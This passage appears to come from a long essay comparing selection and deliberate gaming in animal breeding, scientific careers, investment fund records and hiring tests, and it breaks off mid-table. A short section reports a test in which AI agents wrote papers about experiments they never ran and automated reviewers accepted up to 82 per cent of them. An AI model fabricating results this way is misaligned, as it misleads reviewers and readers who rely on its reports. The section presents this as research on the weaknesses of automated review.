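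Results under commercial conditions have been less dramatic than Muir's. Ellen and colleagues selected individually housed hens based on how well their relatives survived in family cages. Compared with unselected hens, the selected line lived 13 days longer in the first generation, 12 days less in the fifth and 19 days longer in the sixth. Survival records arrive late in a hen's life, so the breeders had to choose many parents with little survival data. Muir also told Prosocial World that a pig company's new owners discarded its group-selected pigs because the pigs lost fights when farmers mixed them with others.

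Dairy breeders instead broadened the score. An index weights each trait by its value and ranks animals by the total. VanRaden records that the main American index covered only yield in 1971, added length of productive life and udder health in 1994, and added fertility and ease of calving in 2003. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* dates the end of the fertility decline to this last change. The index's April 2025 update put more weight on the survival of cows and heifers, according to *Lifetime Merit Indexes* from CDCB, the American dairy breeding council.

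Such a correction can preserve most of the gain in protein. With the Israeli genetic correlation of −0.38, breeders who knew every animal's genetic merit exactly could hold fertility constant and still get √(1 − 0.38²), or 92.5 per cent, of the maximum gain. The main difficulty is measurement. Heritability is only 0.05, so a cow's own record is weak evidence of her genes for conception, and breeders need records from many relatives.

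Breeders also need to measure the right thing. Muir and colleagues describe a flighty strain of chickens and a more docile one. After a fright, the flighty birds' heart rate returned to normal sooner. The docile birds may have been too frightened to move, so a breeder who selected for calm behavior could end up with fearful birds.

With enough measurements, breeders can improve several traits together. Muir's group-selected hens laid more and lived longer, with no change in egg weight. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* covers a programme that tracks shell strength, feathering and mortality as well as laying. It reports genetic gains in most measures of laying and falling mortality in both single and group cages, though the gains in laying were only about half as large in group cages.

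### From hens to researchers

*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (2023) uses poultry breeding to argue for evaluating groups of scientists instead of individuals. Muir is more cautious. In *Down with the Pecking Order*, an article in *Purdue Alumnus*, he accepts the analogy with conditions, but says that human culture "evolves by learning" and that he can speak only about genetics. Unlike a hen's genes, which are fixed for life, a researcher's learned habits can change, so heritabilities from farms can't be used to estimate how faithfully one laboratory's methods pass to the next.

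The trade-off may also differ. A prolific researcher might take students and equipment from colleagues, or might give them data and advice that improve their work. To apply the breeders' condition to a university department, someone would have to estimate how many sound findings each colleague gains or loses for every extra paper the researcher publishes.

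## Records of science: has selection lowered research quality?

Historical records of science lack the unselected control line and full record of descent that made the breeding experiments convincing. Researchers can still check each part of the selection account separately, asking whether output decides who gets jobs, whether students adopt their supervisors' methods, and whether careless work brings an advantage.

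### Do publication counts decide who stays?

Smaldino and McElreath cite figures from the CNRS, France's national research organisation, where newly hired evolutionary biologists had published an average of 12.5 papers in 2005 and 22 in 2013. The blog post *The academic job market has gotten harder, very recently* (2015) quotes more of the original study, by Francois Brischoux and Frederic Angelier, which covered about 55 people. The number of posts and the average standing of the journals hardly changed, but the time recruits had already spent in research rose from 3.25 to 8 years. Brischoux and Angelier report that papers per year also rose, although dividing the averages gives a lower rate in 2013 (22 papers in 8 years) than in 2005 (12.5 in 3.25). Part of the increase in papers therefore probably reflects a longer wait for a job.

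These figures leave out the applicants the CNRS rejected. The strength of selection is measured by the gap between those chosen and the whole applicant pool. If the rejected applicants' publication lists had also doubled, the committees may have selected no more strongly by output in 2013 than in 2005.

Promotion at the CNRS clearly depended on more than output. *Testing bibliometric indicators by their prediction of scientists promotions* (2008) examined about 600 promotions there and found that the best predictor overall was the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each, followed by the number of papers. But even the h-index picked out only half of those promoted. Range restriction may explain some of this, because all the candidates had already been selected once, when they were hired.

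Selection can act on publication output because productive researchers tend to stay productive. *Predicting Publication Success for Biologists* (2013) followed biologists on four continents and found that their publication record before the PhD was the best predictor of their record ten years after it.

A longer publication list doesn't necessarily mean more work, however. In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) counted scientists' papers over ten years, comparing those at Western institutions who began publishing in 1996–1999 with those who began in 2011–2014. Leibel then divided the credit for each paper among its authors, giving the first author the largest share and the last author the second largest.

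| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Output after dividing the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environment | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

The rise in chemistry disappeared under other reasonable ways of doing the analysis, while the fall in the life sciences held up.

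Leibel points out that the selection account assumes rising output, and concludes that longer publication lists are no evidence that researchers are cutting corners. Leibel is right about the lists, but steady output is weaker evidence against selection, because a field where careless methods had already spread by 1996 would show it too. The main sample also includes only people who kept publishing for at least ten years, so it can't show how those who left had worked.

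The paper count has still become a worse guide to individual output, since a health scientist's publication list is now 40 per cent longer for about the same amount of work. Committees that count papers could have caused this through selection, by hiring people who happened to work in large groups, or through incentives, by giving researchers a reason to look for co-authors. Research may also need larger teams than it used to, in which case this is not a Goodhart effect.

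### Do students inherit their supervisors' methods?

The largest study of inheritance, *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026), measured how widely scientists range across fields. It found that the number of fields a scientist has worked in grows roughly as N^β, where N is the scientist's number of papers so far. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72, so ten times as many papers meant about five times as many fields. For a specialist physicist with a β of 0.23, it meant 1.7 times as many.

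Among 87,840 scientists, β, which is high for generalists and low for specialists, tended to resemble the adviser's. Generalists published fewer papers a year than specialists, and their share among new scientists fell in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined. One would expect this pattern if selection for output were removing a trait that reduces output.

But β measures breadth, not rigour, and a specialist can be very careful. Students may also choose advisers whose interests already match theirs. The fall in generalists could also have happened because each field now takes longer to master. The comparison of output covered only people with careers of 40 years or more, so it doesn't show that generalists lost out on jobs.

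Data sharing is closer to rigour, because it lets others check the work. *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices* (Haven, Abunijela and colleagues, 2023) studied 211 pairs of supervisors and PhD candidates at four Dutch medical centres. The odds that a candidate's paper shared data were 4.6 times as high if the supervisor had ever done so. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 11.4, because only 34 of the candidates' papers shared data. A similar link for open-access publishing was no longer statistically significant after accounting for the institution, so some of the apparent inheritance may come from working in the same place.

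Haven and colleagues caution that researchers can share data from sloppy studies too, and that students may influence supervisors. They looked only at papers from students' theses, but the selection account requires the habit to last until the student runs a laboratory and trains others.

### Has research become weaker?

Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, covering papers published between 1960 and 2011, mostly in the social and behavioral sciences. The average power to detect a small effect (a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups) was 0.24, with no trend over time. A study needs about 79 people in each group to reach that power and about 393 to reach the customary 0.8.

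Methodologists had been asking for larger samples since 1962. Selection for output could explain the lack of improvement, but so could the cost of large samples and poor training in statistics. Since power did not decline, selection at most kept it at the low level these fields had reached before the first review. The reviews also covered different fields at different times, which could hide a trend in any one of them.

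Psychology has since improved. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025) analysed 240,355 articles from 2004 to 2024. A p value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The share of significant results that only just qualified, with p between 0.01 and 0.05, fell from 32 per cent before 2012 to about 26 per cent in 2024. That is roughly the share expected from studies with a power of 0.8, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect.

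The median sample in social psychology also grew, from between 80 and 100 people to about 250, according to Bogdan's summary for the Association for Psychological Science, *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*. Other areas of psychology now use samples 50 to 100 per cent larger than a decade ago. For a small effect and two equal groups, going from 90 people to 250 raises power from about 0.16 to 0.35. That is still low, but it is a large improvement in a field where universities kept hiring by publication record, so selection for output doesn't make decline inevitable. This selection may also have weakened, because online recruitment made participants cheaper and researchers now give up fewer papers to collect a large sample.

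Replication projects measure reliability more directly. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They replicated 55 per cent of the findings, or 49 per cent if every paper counts equally. Earlier projects replicated 39 per cent of experiments in psychology, 61 per cent in economics and 62 per cent of social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*.

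The blog post *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call such a rate low without saying what rate would be acceptable. For the selection account, the change in the rate over time matters more than its level. Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend across ten publication years, but that is a short period for a process that works through generations of students, and these projects have no comparable rate for papers from the 1960s.

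The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. We should expect some shrinkage even if every laboratory is honest and careful, because journals that favour significant results also favour results that overestimate the effect by chance. A study with a power of 0.24 that reaches significance overstates its effect about twofold on average. The shrinkage isn't evidence that research used to be better, because it compares studies with their replications rather than with earlier research.

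### Did new researchers improve psychology, or did established ones change?

Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) write that psychologists emerging from seven years of hibernation would not recognise their field, with its larger samples, shared data and preregistered studies. The speed of this improvement suggests that many established researchers changed their methods. If they did, their practices respond to circumstances much faster than the laboratory model allows.

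If careers last 30 years, a third of researchers are new after a decade. If every newcomer used samples of 250 and everyone else stayed at 90, the median paper would still have a sample of 90 unless newcomers wrote more than half of all papers. They might, because doctoral students do much of the research and many soon leave. But when a student runs a larger study in an old laboratory, the laboratory has changed its practice, and whether that counts as selection depends on whether the unit is the researcher or the laboratory.

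Doctoral theses give little sign that newcomers were far ahead. Brohmer and Hoffmann (2025), in *The struggle to make transparency mainstream*, coded 379 studies from 91 theses written between 2018 and 2022 in two German-speaking psychology departments. Practices such as data sharing and preregistration became only modestly more common. The department where these practices were better established did not differ significantly from the other, which also counts against the idea that students strongly inherit the local culture. However, the theses came from only two departments, and this result doesn't concern how large the studies' samples were.

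Someone could settle the question by linking Bogdan's articles to their authors and splitting the change between established researchers and newcomers, as economists split productivity growth. In a hypothetical example, authors who published in both periods write half of the later papers, and their share of barely significant results falls from 32 to 29 per cent. Newcomers write the other half, and their share is 23 per cent. If the authors who left had also averaged 32 per cent, established researchers account for 1.5 percentage points of the six-point fall and newcomers for 4.5.

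The newcomers' part would have to be split further. Careful supervisors may have trained more of the people who stayed in the field, which is selection, or students of every supervisor may have learned the new standards from a methods course. A record of who supervised whom, with each supervisor's own p values, would distinguish the two explanations.

### Does unreliable work bring rewards?

Unreliable papers sometimes attract more attention than reliable ones. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers from the three earlier replication projects. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded. The gap persisted after the failures became public, and only 12 per cent of the later citations Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked mentioned the failure.

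Bogdan found the opposite, that psychology articles with stronger p values receive more citations. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that the gap in psychology alone is small and not significant. The papers they studied are also older than many of those in Bogdan's data, which show the reward for strong results growing over time. Top journals used to publish weaker results than other journals and now publish stronger ones. However, researchers at the highest-ranked universities still tend to report the weakest p values. Bogdan attributes two thirds of the link between university rank and weak p values to these researchers' preference for laborious and expensive topics.

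Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and referees accept less certain results when they are more interesting. If so, collider bias could explain why papers that fail to replicate are cited more. A paper could get published for being either interesting or reliable, so the less reliable published papers would tend to be the more interesting ones. The citation gap doesn't show that unreliability itself brings citations, because the comparison leaves out rejected papers.

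Careers depend more on authors' records than on single papers, and the evidence on those records goes against the selection account. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, report that papers by authors with more publications and more citations were more likely to replicate, while a paper's own citations made no difference. Most of the replicability scores are estimates that a model predicted from the text of more than 14,000 papers (University of Notre Dame, *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*).

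Collider bias would make output and care look negatively related among those hired, so it can't easily explain a positive link. But a positive link doesn't rule out a trade-off within each person. Able or well-funded researchers may publish more and work more carefully, yet any one of them might still publish more by taking less care. Age could also contribute to the link, because researchers accumulate papers as they get older and experience may improve their work.

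### Could questionable practices explain the problems instead?

The main rival explanation is that researchers bend the rules to get publishable results. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) reports results from a survey that Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec sent to 5,964 psychologists at major American universities. Of those who answered, 63 per cent admitted that they had failed to report all their outcomes, 56 per cent that they had decided to collect more data after checking whether a result was significant, and 38 per cent that they had decided whether to exclude data after checking the effect of excluding it.

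Such habits can do harm without looking like fraud. Testing 50 people, then adding another 50 and testing again if the first result isn't significant, raises the chance of a false positive from 5 per cent to about 8. A researcher might do this to get a paper out of a failed study, which is gaming, or because their supervisor always did and collecting more data seems sensible when the answer is unclear. The survey counts both, so it shows that the practices were common but not how they spread.

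*The Lost Decades in Psychological Science* (2020), a blog post, argues that as the pressure to publish grew, psychologists found ways to get significant results from smaller samples. If so, statistical power should have fallen as the pressure rose. The 44 reviews show no such fall, but they cover several fields, and psychologists could have adopted these practices without shrinking their samples.

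Selection and deliberate response predict different things in several situations:

| What to observe | If selection is responsible | If researchers respond to rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The same laboratories before and after a funder starts counting papers | Methods stay the same | Methods soon change |
| Researchers who gain a permanent post | They keep their habits | They drop practices that only served to get the post |
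| People who leave research, compared with those who stay | Leavers were more rigorous | No particular difference |
| What researchers believe about their methods | They sincerely think them sound | Many know that they are not |

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) provides some evidence on the second row. It followed American academics before and after they gained tenure. Afterwards, they tended to do more novel research but write fewer highly successful papers, and those outside the laboratory sciences tended to publish less. So the same people do change how they work when their circumstances change. But the study measured output and novelty, not rigour, and it did not include people who were refused tenure.

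The fourth row gives selection some support. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study by Vankov and colleagues, which found that many psychologists misunderstood statistical power. The misunderstandings mostly seem to make positive results more likely, while mistakes that would damage a career are much less common. Selection would produce that pattern among people doing their best, but so would wishful thinking, since a researcher has little reason to question a mistake that keeps producing papers.

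The first and third rows would be the most informative, but both require a measure of rigour for individual researchers, including those who left. Leibel's and Lin's career data don't include one.

### AI-written papers and automated reviewers

Journals and conferences select papers, and AI has made it much easier to produce candidates. A researcher can generate many manuscripts and submit the ones that an automated reviewer rates highest. Errors that the reviewer can't detect then get through, even if neither the researcher nor the system that writes the papers intends to deceive.

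*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the evidence that such errors are hard to see. In one deliberate test, AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and automated reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of the papers. In an audit of two AI research systems, a checker that saw only the manuscript detected problems with 53.7 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent when the checker had the records of how the system had done the work.

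Liu and colleagues built a model in which authors write either safe papers designed for acceptance or exploratory ones, and reviewers either read carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. Practices with a greater net benefit become more common. Suppose that careful reviewers accept 40 per cent of exploratory papers and 20 per cent of safe ones, that superficial reviewers accept 30 and 50 per cent respectively, and that an acceptance is worth 10 points. If both kinds of paper take the same effort to write, safe papers have the greater net benefit when more than half of reviews are superficial. If AI reduces the effort of writing a safe paper by the equivalent of one point, that threshold falls to a quarter.

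More safe papers can then mean more submissions, which tempts reviewers to save time, and this further increases the advantage of safe papers. The reviewing load is already heavy. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, handled 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews in 2026. Liu and colleagues present their result as a warning, not a forecast. Their equations fit two different processes. Authors may switch to safe papers because they see what gets accepted, or authors who already write them may get more of the jobs.

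## Records of investment funds: survivors, winners and what they earn next

Investment funds leave better records than laboratories do. Researchers can look up the returns of funds that later closed, and can follow both the manager a client hired and the ones it passed over.

A long winning record can be pure luck. Suppose 1,000 fund managers have no skill, so each has an even chance of finishing in the top half of the rankings each year. About 500 will finish there in the first year, about 250 in both of the first two years, and about 31 in all five. An investor who saw only those 31 records would have good reason to think the managers were skilled, even though none of them were.

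The score here is a fund's past return, and the target is the manager's skill, or the future return an investor hopes to get from it. Researchers usually estimate skill by *alpha*, the return beyond what a passive investment with the same exposure to risk would have earned. Selection by returns leads to two errors. Averages of surviving funds overstate the whole industry's performance, and an investor who hires a manager for a good record tends to get less than the record suggested.

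### Averages that leave out the closed funds

Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, followed all known diversified American share funds from 1962 to 1995. Of 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared by the end, mostly through merger or liquidation. The funds that disappeared had earned about 4 per cent a year less than the survivors.

To measure the resulting bias, they built every possible sample of a given length from the data, once with all the funds and once with only those still open at the end. Leaving out the closed funds raised the average return by 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples, 0.37 in five-year samples and 0.66 in ten-year samples. In samples longer than 15 years, the bias levelled off at about 1 percentage point a year.

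The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several bad years, not one. Suppose a fund closes when its total return over any two consecutive years is too low. A return from the middle of the sample has passed two tests, one with the year before and one with the year after. A return from the final year has passed only the first, so some funds that did terribly that year are still in the sample and will close later. These less-filtered returns make up a smaller share of a longer sample, so the bias is larger. If funds closed after a single bad year, every year's returns would pass the same test and the sample's length would make no difference. In simulations by Carhart and colleagues, a one-year rule produced a bias of 0.40 points at every length, while a five-year rule produced 0.20 points in one-year samples and 0.66 in 30-year ones.

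Records that include only surviving funds usually understate how reliably good funds stay good. Take the 1,000 funds without skill again. Over two years, about 250 finish in the top half twice, 250 only in the first year, 250 only in the second, and 250 in neither. If half of the last group then closes, 375 of the first year's losers remain, and 250 of them, or two thirds, finished in the top half in the second year, compared with half of the first year's winners. Past failure now looks like a sign of future success because many of the funds that failed twice are missing.

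The real data show a similar distortion. Carhart and colleagues ranked funds each year by their alpha over the previous three years. Among all funds, the top tenth's alpha in the following year exceeded the bottom tenth's by 0.36 points a month. Among survivors, the gap was only 0.18. This is weakened correlation, and it requires no change in how anybody manages money. (A one-year closure rule could have the opposite effect if some funds took more risk than others, since a risky fund that survives has probably had high returns.)

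Carhart and colleagues conclude that differences in performance do persist, but this is more useful for avoiding bad funds than for finding good ones. The top tenth of funds had an alpha of about zero in the following year, while the bottom tenth lost 0.36 percentage points a month. Fees are one lasting cause, as funds that charged one percentage point more returned about one point less to investors.

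### Funds that close because of bad luck

Adding closed funds back to the data corrects the average return but biases estimates of skill downwards. Linnainmaa (2013), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, explains that some funds close after bad luck and so have no chance to improve their poor records. Lucky funds stay open, and their luck tends to average out over time.

In a hypothetical industry, every manager has a true alpha of zero, and luck puts each fund's return 3 points above or below the benchmark each year with equal probability. Funds with a bad first year close, and the others run for one more year. Half of the funds then leave a record of −3. The other half average 1.5 points a year, because their second-year results average zero. The average across funds is −0.75, although no manager is worse than the benchmark. An investor who put equal amounts into every open fund each year would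 still earn the benchmark return. The reverse bias therefore affects judgments of managers but not calculations of what investors earned.

Larocco (2013), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias (Digest Summary)*, reports that Linnainmaa estimated the bias at 0.43 percentage points a year by one method and 0.46 to 0.62 by another. After correction for the bias, most funds still had negative alphas, but about 12 per cent had alphas above 2 per cent a year after fees. That share depends heavily on the statistical model. Linnainmaa's 2010 draft put the bias higher, at 0.76 to 0.85 percentage points, but found practically no funds with alphas above 2 per cent after adjusting for common investment styles.

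Returns are too noisy to separate skill from luck in individual funds. In one of the draft's models, luck moves a fund's annual return by a standard deviation of 8.5 points. A manager with a true alpha of 2 points would need about 72 years for the average measured alpha to be two standard errors above zero.

The IAA Active Managers Council's *Rethinking Survivorship Bias in Active/Passive Comparisons* (2021) cites Linnainmaa's point that judging skill requires knowing how funds that closed would have performed had they survived. The point is sound, but the council represents firms that sell active management and benefits from a more favorable view of their records.

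### What managers earn after a client hires them

Plan sponsors, such as pension plans and endowments, choose outside firms to invest their money. Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors*, examined the decisions of 3,400 sponsors between 1994 and 2003. The sponsors hired managers who had beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but on average these managers did not beat their benchmarks after being hired.

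CXO Advisory's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* gives figures from a 2006 draft. Managers hired to invest in American shares had beaten their benchmarks by a total of 12.0 points over the three years before hiring, and beat them by 0.7 points over the three years after. For international shares the figures were 15.5 and 9.8. So about 6 per cent of the lead lasted for American shares and 63 per cent for international shares. This regression to the mean suggests how much of each record was luck. The international managers may have been more skilled, though a badly matched benchmark would also produce a lead that lasts.

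According to Institutional Investor's *The Futility of the Chase*, the managers whom the sponsors dismissed were 3.3 points ahead of their benchmarks after three years, while the newly hired managers were 1 point ahead. The published paper is more cautious, reporting that returns after a dismissal were usually indistinguishable from the benchmark and that sponsors who had kept their old managers would have done no differently. In both accounts, the average switch gained nothing, even before the cost of selling one portfolio and buying another.

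A separate study by Scott Stewart and colleagues, described in Institutional Investor, found that the managers who did best in one year earned 3.2 points less the next year than those who had done worst. Regression to the mean alone would not put the former winners below the former losers.

*Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) covers 5,245 hiring decisions by American sponsors between 2002 and 2017, and compares each hired manager with the others the sponsor could have hired. The hired managers were 3.71 points ahead of the alternatives in the three years before hiring and 0.93 points behind in the three years after. Public pension plans, whose hires trailed by 1.17 points, accounted for the whole deficit. Other sponsors did about as well as if they had chosen at random.

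Personal connections, as well as past returns, affected which managers won contracts. A typical candidate had about a 1 per cent chance of getting a given contract. A personal connection between the sponsor's staff and the manager's raised that chance by 18 per cent, while moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance raised it by 29 per cent. Connections mattered most for small firms seeking their first contract with a sponsor. Connected managers earned no higher returns for their clients than unconnected ones and charged no lower fees.

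This makes the hiring record a less pure case of selection than it first appears. Investment firms sponsor conferences where their staff meet pension officials. A firm that sponsors them to win contracts, without improving its investments, has changed its behavior to get chosen. That resembles gaming, although the firm raises its chances of being hired directly rather than through its returns.

### How often winners repeat

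*U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues) tracked American stock funds that did well in 2021. Its publisher, S&P Dow Jones Indices, sells the indices followed by passive funds that compete with active ones, so it benefits when active managers look unreliable. The table shows the proportion of 2021's best funds that stayed in the same part of the rankings in each of the next four years.

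| Type of fund | Stayed in the top half (chance rate 6.25%) | Stayed in the top quarter (chance rate 0.39%) |
|---|---|---|
| All domestic funds | 7.92% | 0% |
| Large companies | 4.49% | 0% |
| Mid-sized companies | 8.20% | 0% |
| Small companies | 9.76% | 2.42% |
| Companies of all sizes | 6.56% | 0% |

The large-company funds are the only group whose top-half figure is below the chance rate. Of those 334 funds, 15 stayed in the top half, while chance would give about 21. Ganti and colleagues emphasize this result and take it as evidence that success tends to be luck, but a gap of that size is not unusual in random data. The zeros in the last column are also weak evidence, because only 505 domestic funds started in the top quarter and chance alone would leave about two of them there.

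Of the 334 large-company funds, 196 were still in the top half after 2022, 23 after 2023, 17 after 2024 and 15 after 2025. Independent luck would have removed about half of the remaining funds each year, but most of those left dropped out in 2023 and few did afterwards. The most likely explanation is that the kinds of shares held by most of the earlier winners fell behind the market in 2023.

The results therefore depend on the starting year. Among the domestic funds in the top half in 2023, 49 per cent stayed there in both of the next two years, about twice the 25 per cent expected by chance. Of the small-company funds in the top quarter for 2016 to 2020, 58 per cent fell to the bottom quarter for 2021 to 2025. Over the same two periods, 47 per cent of the top quarter of high-yield bond funds, which lend to riskier companies, stayed in the top quarter.

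Such swings could also explain why Stewart's winners went on to do worse than his losers. When many funds hold similar shares, their errors are correlated, so a client who hires the recent winners may be buying one investment style just before it goes out of favor.

### Could money flows hide real skill?

Berk and Green (2004) argue in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* that returns would not persist even if some managers were much better than others. In their model, investors judge managers by past returns and move money to those they expect to beat the benchmark. Beating it becomes harder as a fund grows, because good ideas are limited and large trades move prices. Investors keep adding money until they no longer expect the fund to beat the benchmark.

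For example, suppose that an able manager can beat the benchmark by 4 per cent before costs. The fee is 1 per cent, and trading costs take another 1 per cent for every billion dollars in the fund. With one billion dollars, investors beat the benchmark by 2 per cent. This attracts more money until the fund reaches three billion, when the fee and trading costs use up the 4 per cent and investors only match the benchmark. A manager who can beat the benchmark by only 2 per cent before costs ends up with one billion dollars, and those investors also match the benchmark. The two managers now have the same returns after costs, although the abler one collects 30 million dollars a year in fees and the other 10 million.

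If this is right, past returns stop predicting future returns because investors act on them, which is a Goodhart effect. The chosen fund grows and its returns fall as a result. That fall is within-unit change in the Price equation, so selection alone doesn't cause the effect. The manager can be equally skilled and honest throughout, so it isn't gaming either.

By this argument, a fund's failure to keep outperforming does not show that its manager lacks skill. Berk and Green's 2002 working paper finds that fund flows and survival rates are consistent with 80 per cent of managers having enough skill to cover their fees, though that figure depends on the model. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimate that 75 per cent of funds have an alpha of zero after expenses, as the model predicts. But a fund would also have an alpha of zero if its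 manager had only ever had enough skill to cover its expenses, with no larger advantage for growth to erode.

Other evidence fits the model less well. In the model, investors leave a bad fund until its expected returns recover, which should prevent the lasting losses that Carhart and colleagues found in the bottom tenth of funds. The model also predicts that newly hired managers will match the alternatives, but they fell behind. Goyal and colleagues doubt that growth explains this deficit, because the typical contract was only 0.1 per cent of the manager's existing assets. Their argument is weaker if several clients hire the same successful manager at once, as may happen, but the combined inflow would have to be many times the typical contract. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, also finds an error in how the model treats changes in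 a fund's size caused by its own investment returns.

The investor faces the same shortfall whether the record came from luck, which ends, or from skill, whose advantage disappears as other investors add money. We cannot tell from the persistence tables whether the manager was worth the fee, because that depends on which explanation is right.

### When a firm runs many funds and advertises the winner

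Some fund companies select funds before the public sees any returns. In *incubation*, a company starts several funds privately and later opens some of them to outside investors. If ten funds have equal skill and luck gives their annual returns a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points, the best should beat the group's average by about 13 points in a year. An investor who doesn't know about the other nine cannot correct for this.

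Almost a quarter of new American funds between 1996 and 2005 began in incubation, according to Darden's *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5 per cent after adjusting for risk and drew more money when they opened, but then lost their advantage.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether we look at the funds or at the company that runs them. Each fund may invest honestly and without responding to its score, so among funds it is selection. But the company set up the contest to obtain a record it can advertise, so at the company level it can be gaming. *Star Creation*, an article on the practice, calls it misleading because companies quietly close the losing funds and don't disclose the selection. Some companies also subsidize their funds while they are private and stop once the public can invest.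 A subsidy raises the fund's own returns to improve its record, so it is gaming at both levels.

Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that companies also released many incubated funds that had done badly, often in categories that were attracting a lot of money. The companies apparently wanted the fees that a popular category could bring in even without an impressive record.

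### Shortfall without much decline

The evidence for shortfall is strong, since both hired managers and incubated funds lost most or all of their earlier lead. There is little evidence that selecting by returns lowers the general level of skill, and closures probably raise it. Evans (2009), in *Does Alpha Really Matter?*, found that companies choose which funds to close by total returns rather than risk-adjusted returns, which measure skill better. But the closed funds in Carhart and colleagues' data had lower alphas than the survivors, so closing funds by total returns removed worse ones on average.

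The public pension plans come closest to an exception, because the managers they hired did slightly worse than the alternatives. This hurt the plans, but it doesn't show that managers in general became less skilled.

Barras and colleagues found that skilled funds were fairly common before 1996 and had almost vanished by 2006. But they measured skill after expenses, so higher fees, tougher competition or the growth of successful funds could have caused the decline even if no manager became less able. The finding is also not evidence that the decline came from investors choosing funds by past returns.

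These records also don't show managers passing their methods on to new managers. A client who hires a manager gives that manager more money, but doesn't create new managers with the same methods. Methods could be copied in finance, as they are in the laboratory simulations, if the assistants of lucky risk-takers later founded their own funds, but none of these studies recorded who trained whom.

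## Records of hiring and promotion: what filters let through

An employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done the job, whereas an investor can look up what a rejected fund went on to earn. The employer can usually check a hiring test only against the people it hired, whose scores fall in a narrower range. This range restriction can make a test that picks good workers look almost useless among them.

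The US Army Air Forces measured the size of this effect during the Second World War. Their psychologists tested more than 600,000 men and combined each man's results into a pilot score from 1 to 9. In 1943 they proposed sending about a thousand applicants to pilot training regardless of score. Flanagan (1948), in *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces*, recalls that some officers thought it unwise to run a study that might reveal serious defects in tests that seemed to be working. The study went ahead anyway, and the flying schools could not tell from the men's orders who was in it.

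Of the 1,143 men who entered training, 265 (23 per cent) graduated. Nobody with a score of 1 graduated, while about a quarter of those with a 4 or 5 did, and about half of those with a 7. Thorndike's *Problems and Techniques* (1947) compared how well the tests predicted success in the whole group and among the few men who would have met the much stricter entry standards used at the end of the war.

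| Test | Correlation with success, all 1,036 men analysed | Correlation among the 136 who met the later standards |
|---|---|---|
| Combined pilot score | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| General information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The individual figures are rough because the last column covers only 136 men, but the order of the tests also changed. Someone with records only for the qualified men might have kept the arithmetic test and dropped the coordination test, although coordination was the better predictor among applicants. Thorndike found that correlations fell about twice as far for tests that counted towards the pilot score as for other tests, because selection had most narrowed the range of the abilities those scored tests measured.

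The experiment also showed that a good test can turn away many capable men. About 100 of the graduates had scored 7 or more and about 150 had scored less, so the later cut-off would have rejected roughly three in five of the men who could complete the course. Rejecting them may have been sensible when training places were scarce and most low scorers failed, but nobody could have calculated that proportion from the records of only the men who met the cut-off.

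### How far to correct for the missing applicants

Psychologists call the correlation between a selection method and later job performance the method's *validity*. They usually have data only on employees, so they adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among applicants. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published the standard list of adjusted figures in 1998. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in 2022, and again in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), that many of these adjustments were too large.

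Some validity studies test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired. The employer may have used the test to choose them, so their scores can span a much narrower range than those of all applicants. Other studies test current employees, whom the employer almost always chose in some other way, so the narrowing is usually small. Researchers had estimated the narrowing from studies of applicants and applied it to both kinds, although about 80 per cent of studies tested current employees.

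Suppose a test correlates at 0.25 with performance among a firm's current staff. If a researcher assumes that the staff's scores have 67 per cent of the applicants' standard deviation, the range-restriction formula raises the estimate to 0.36. If the staff's scores in fact vary as much as the applicants', the correct figure is still 0.25.

| Selection method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
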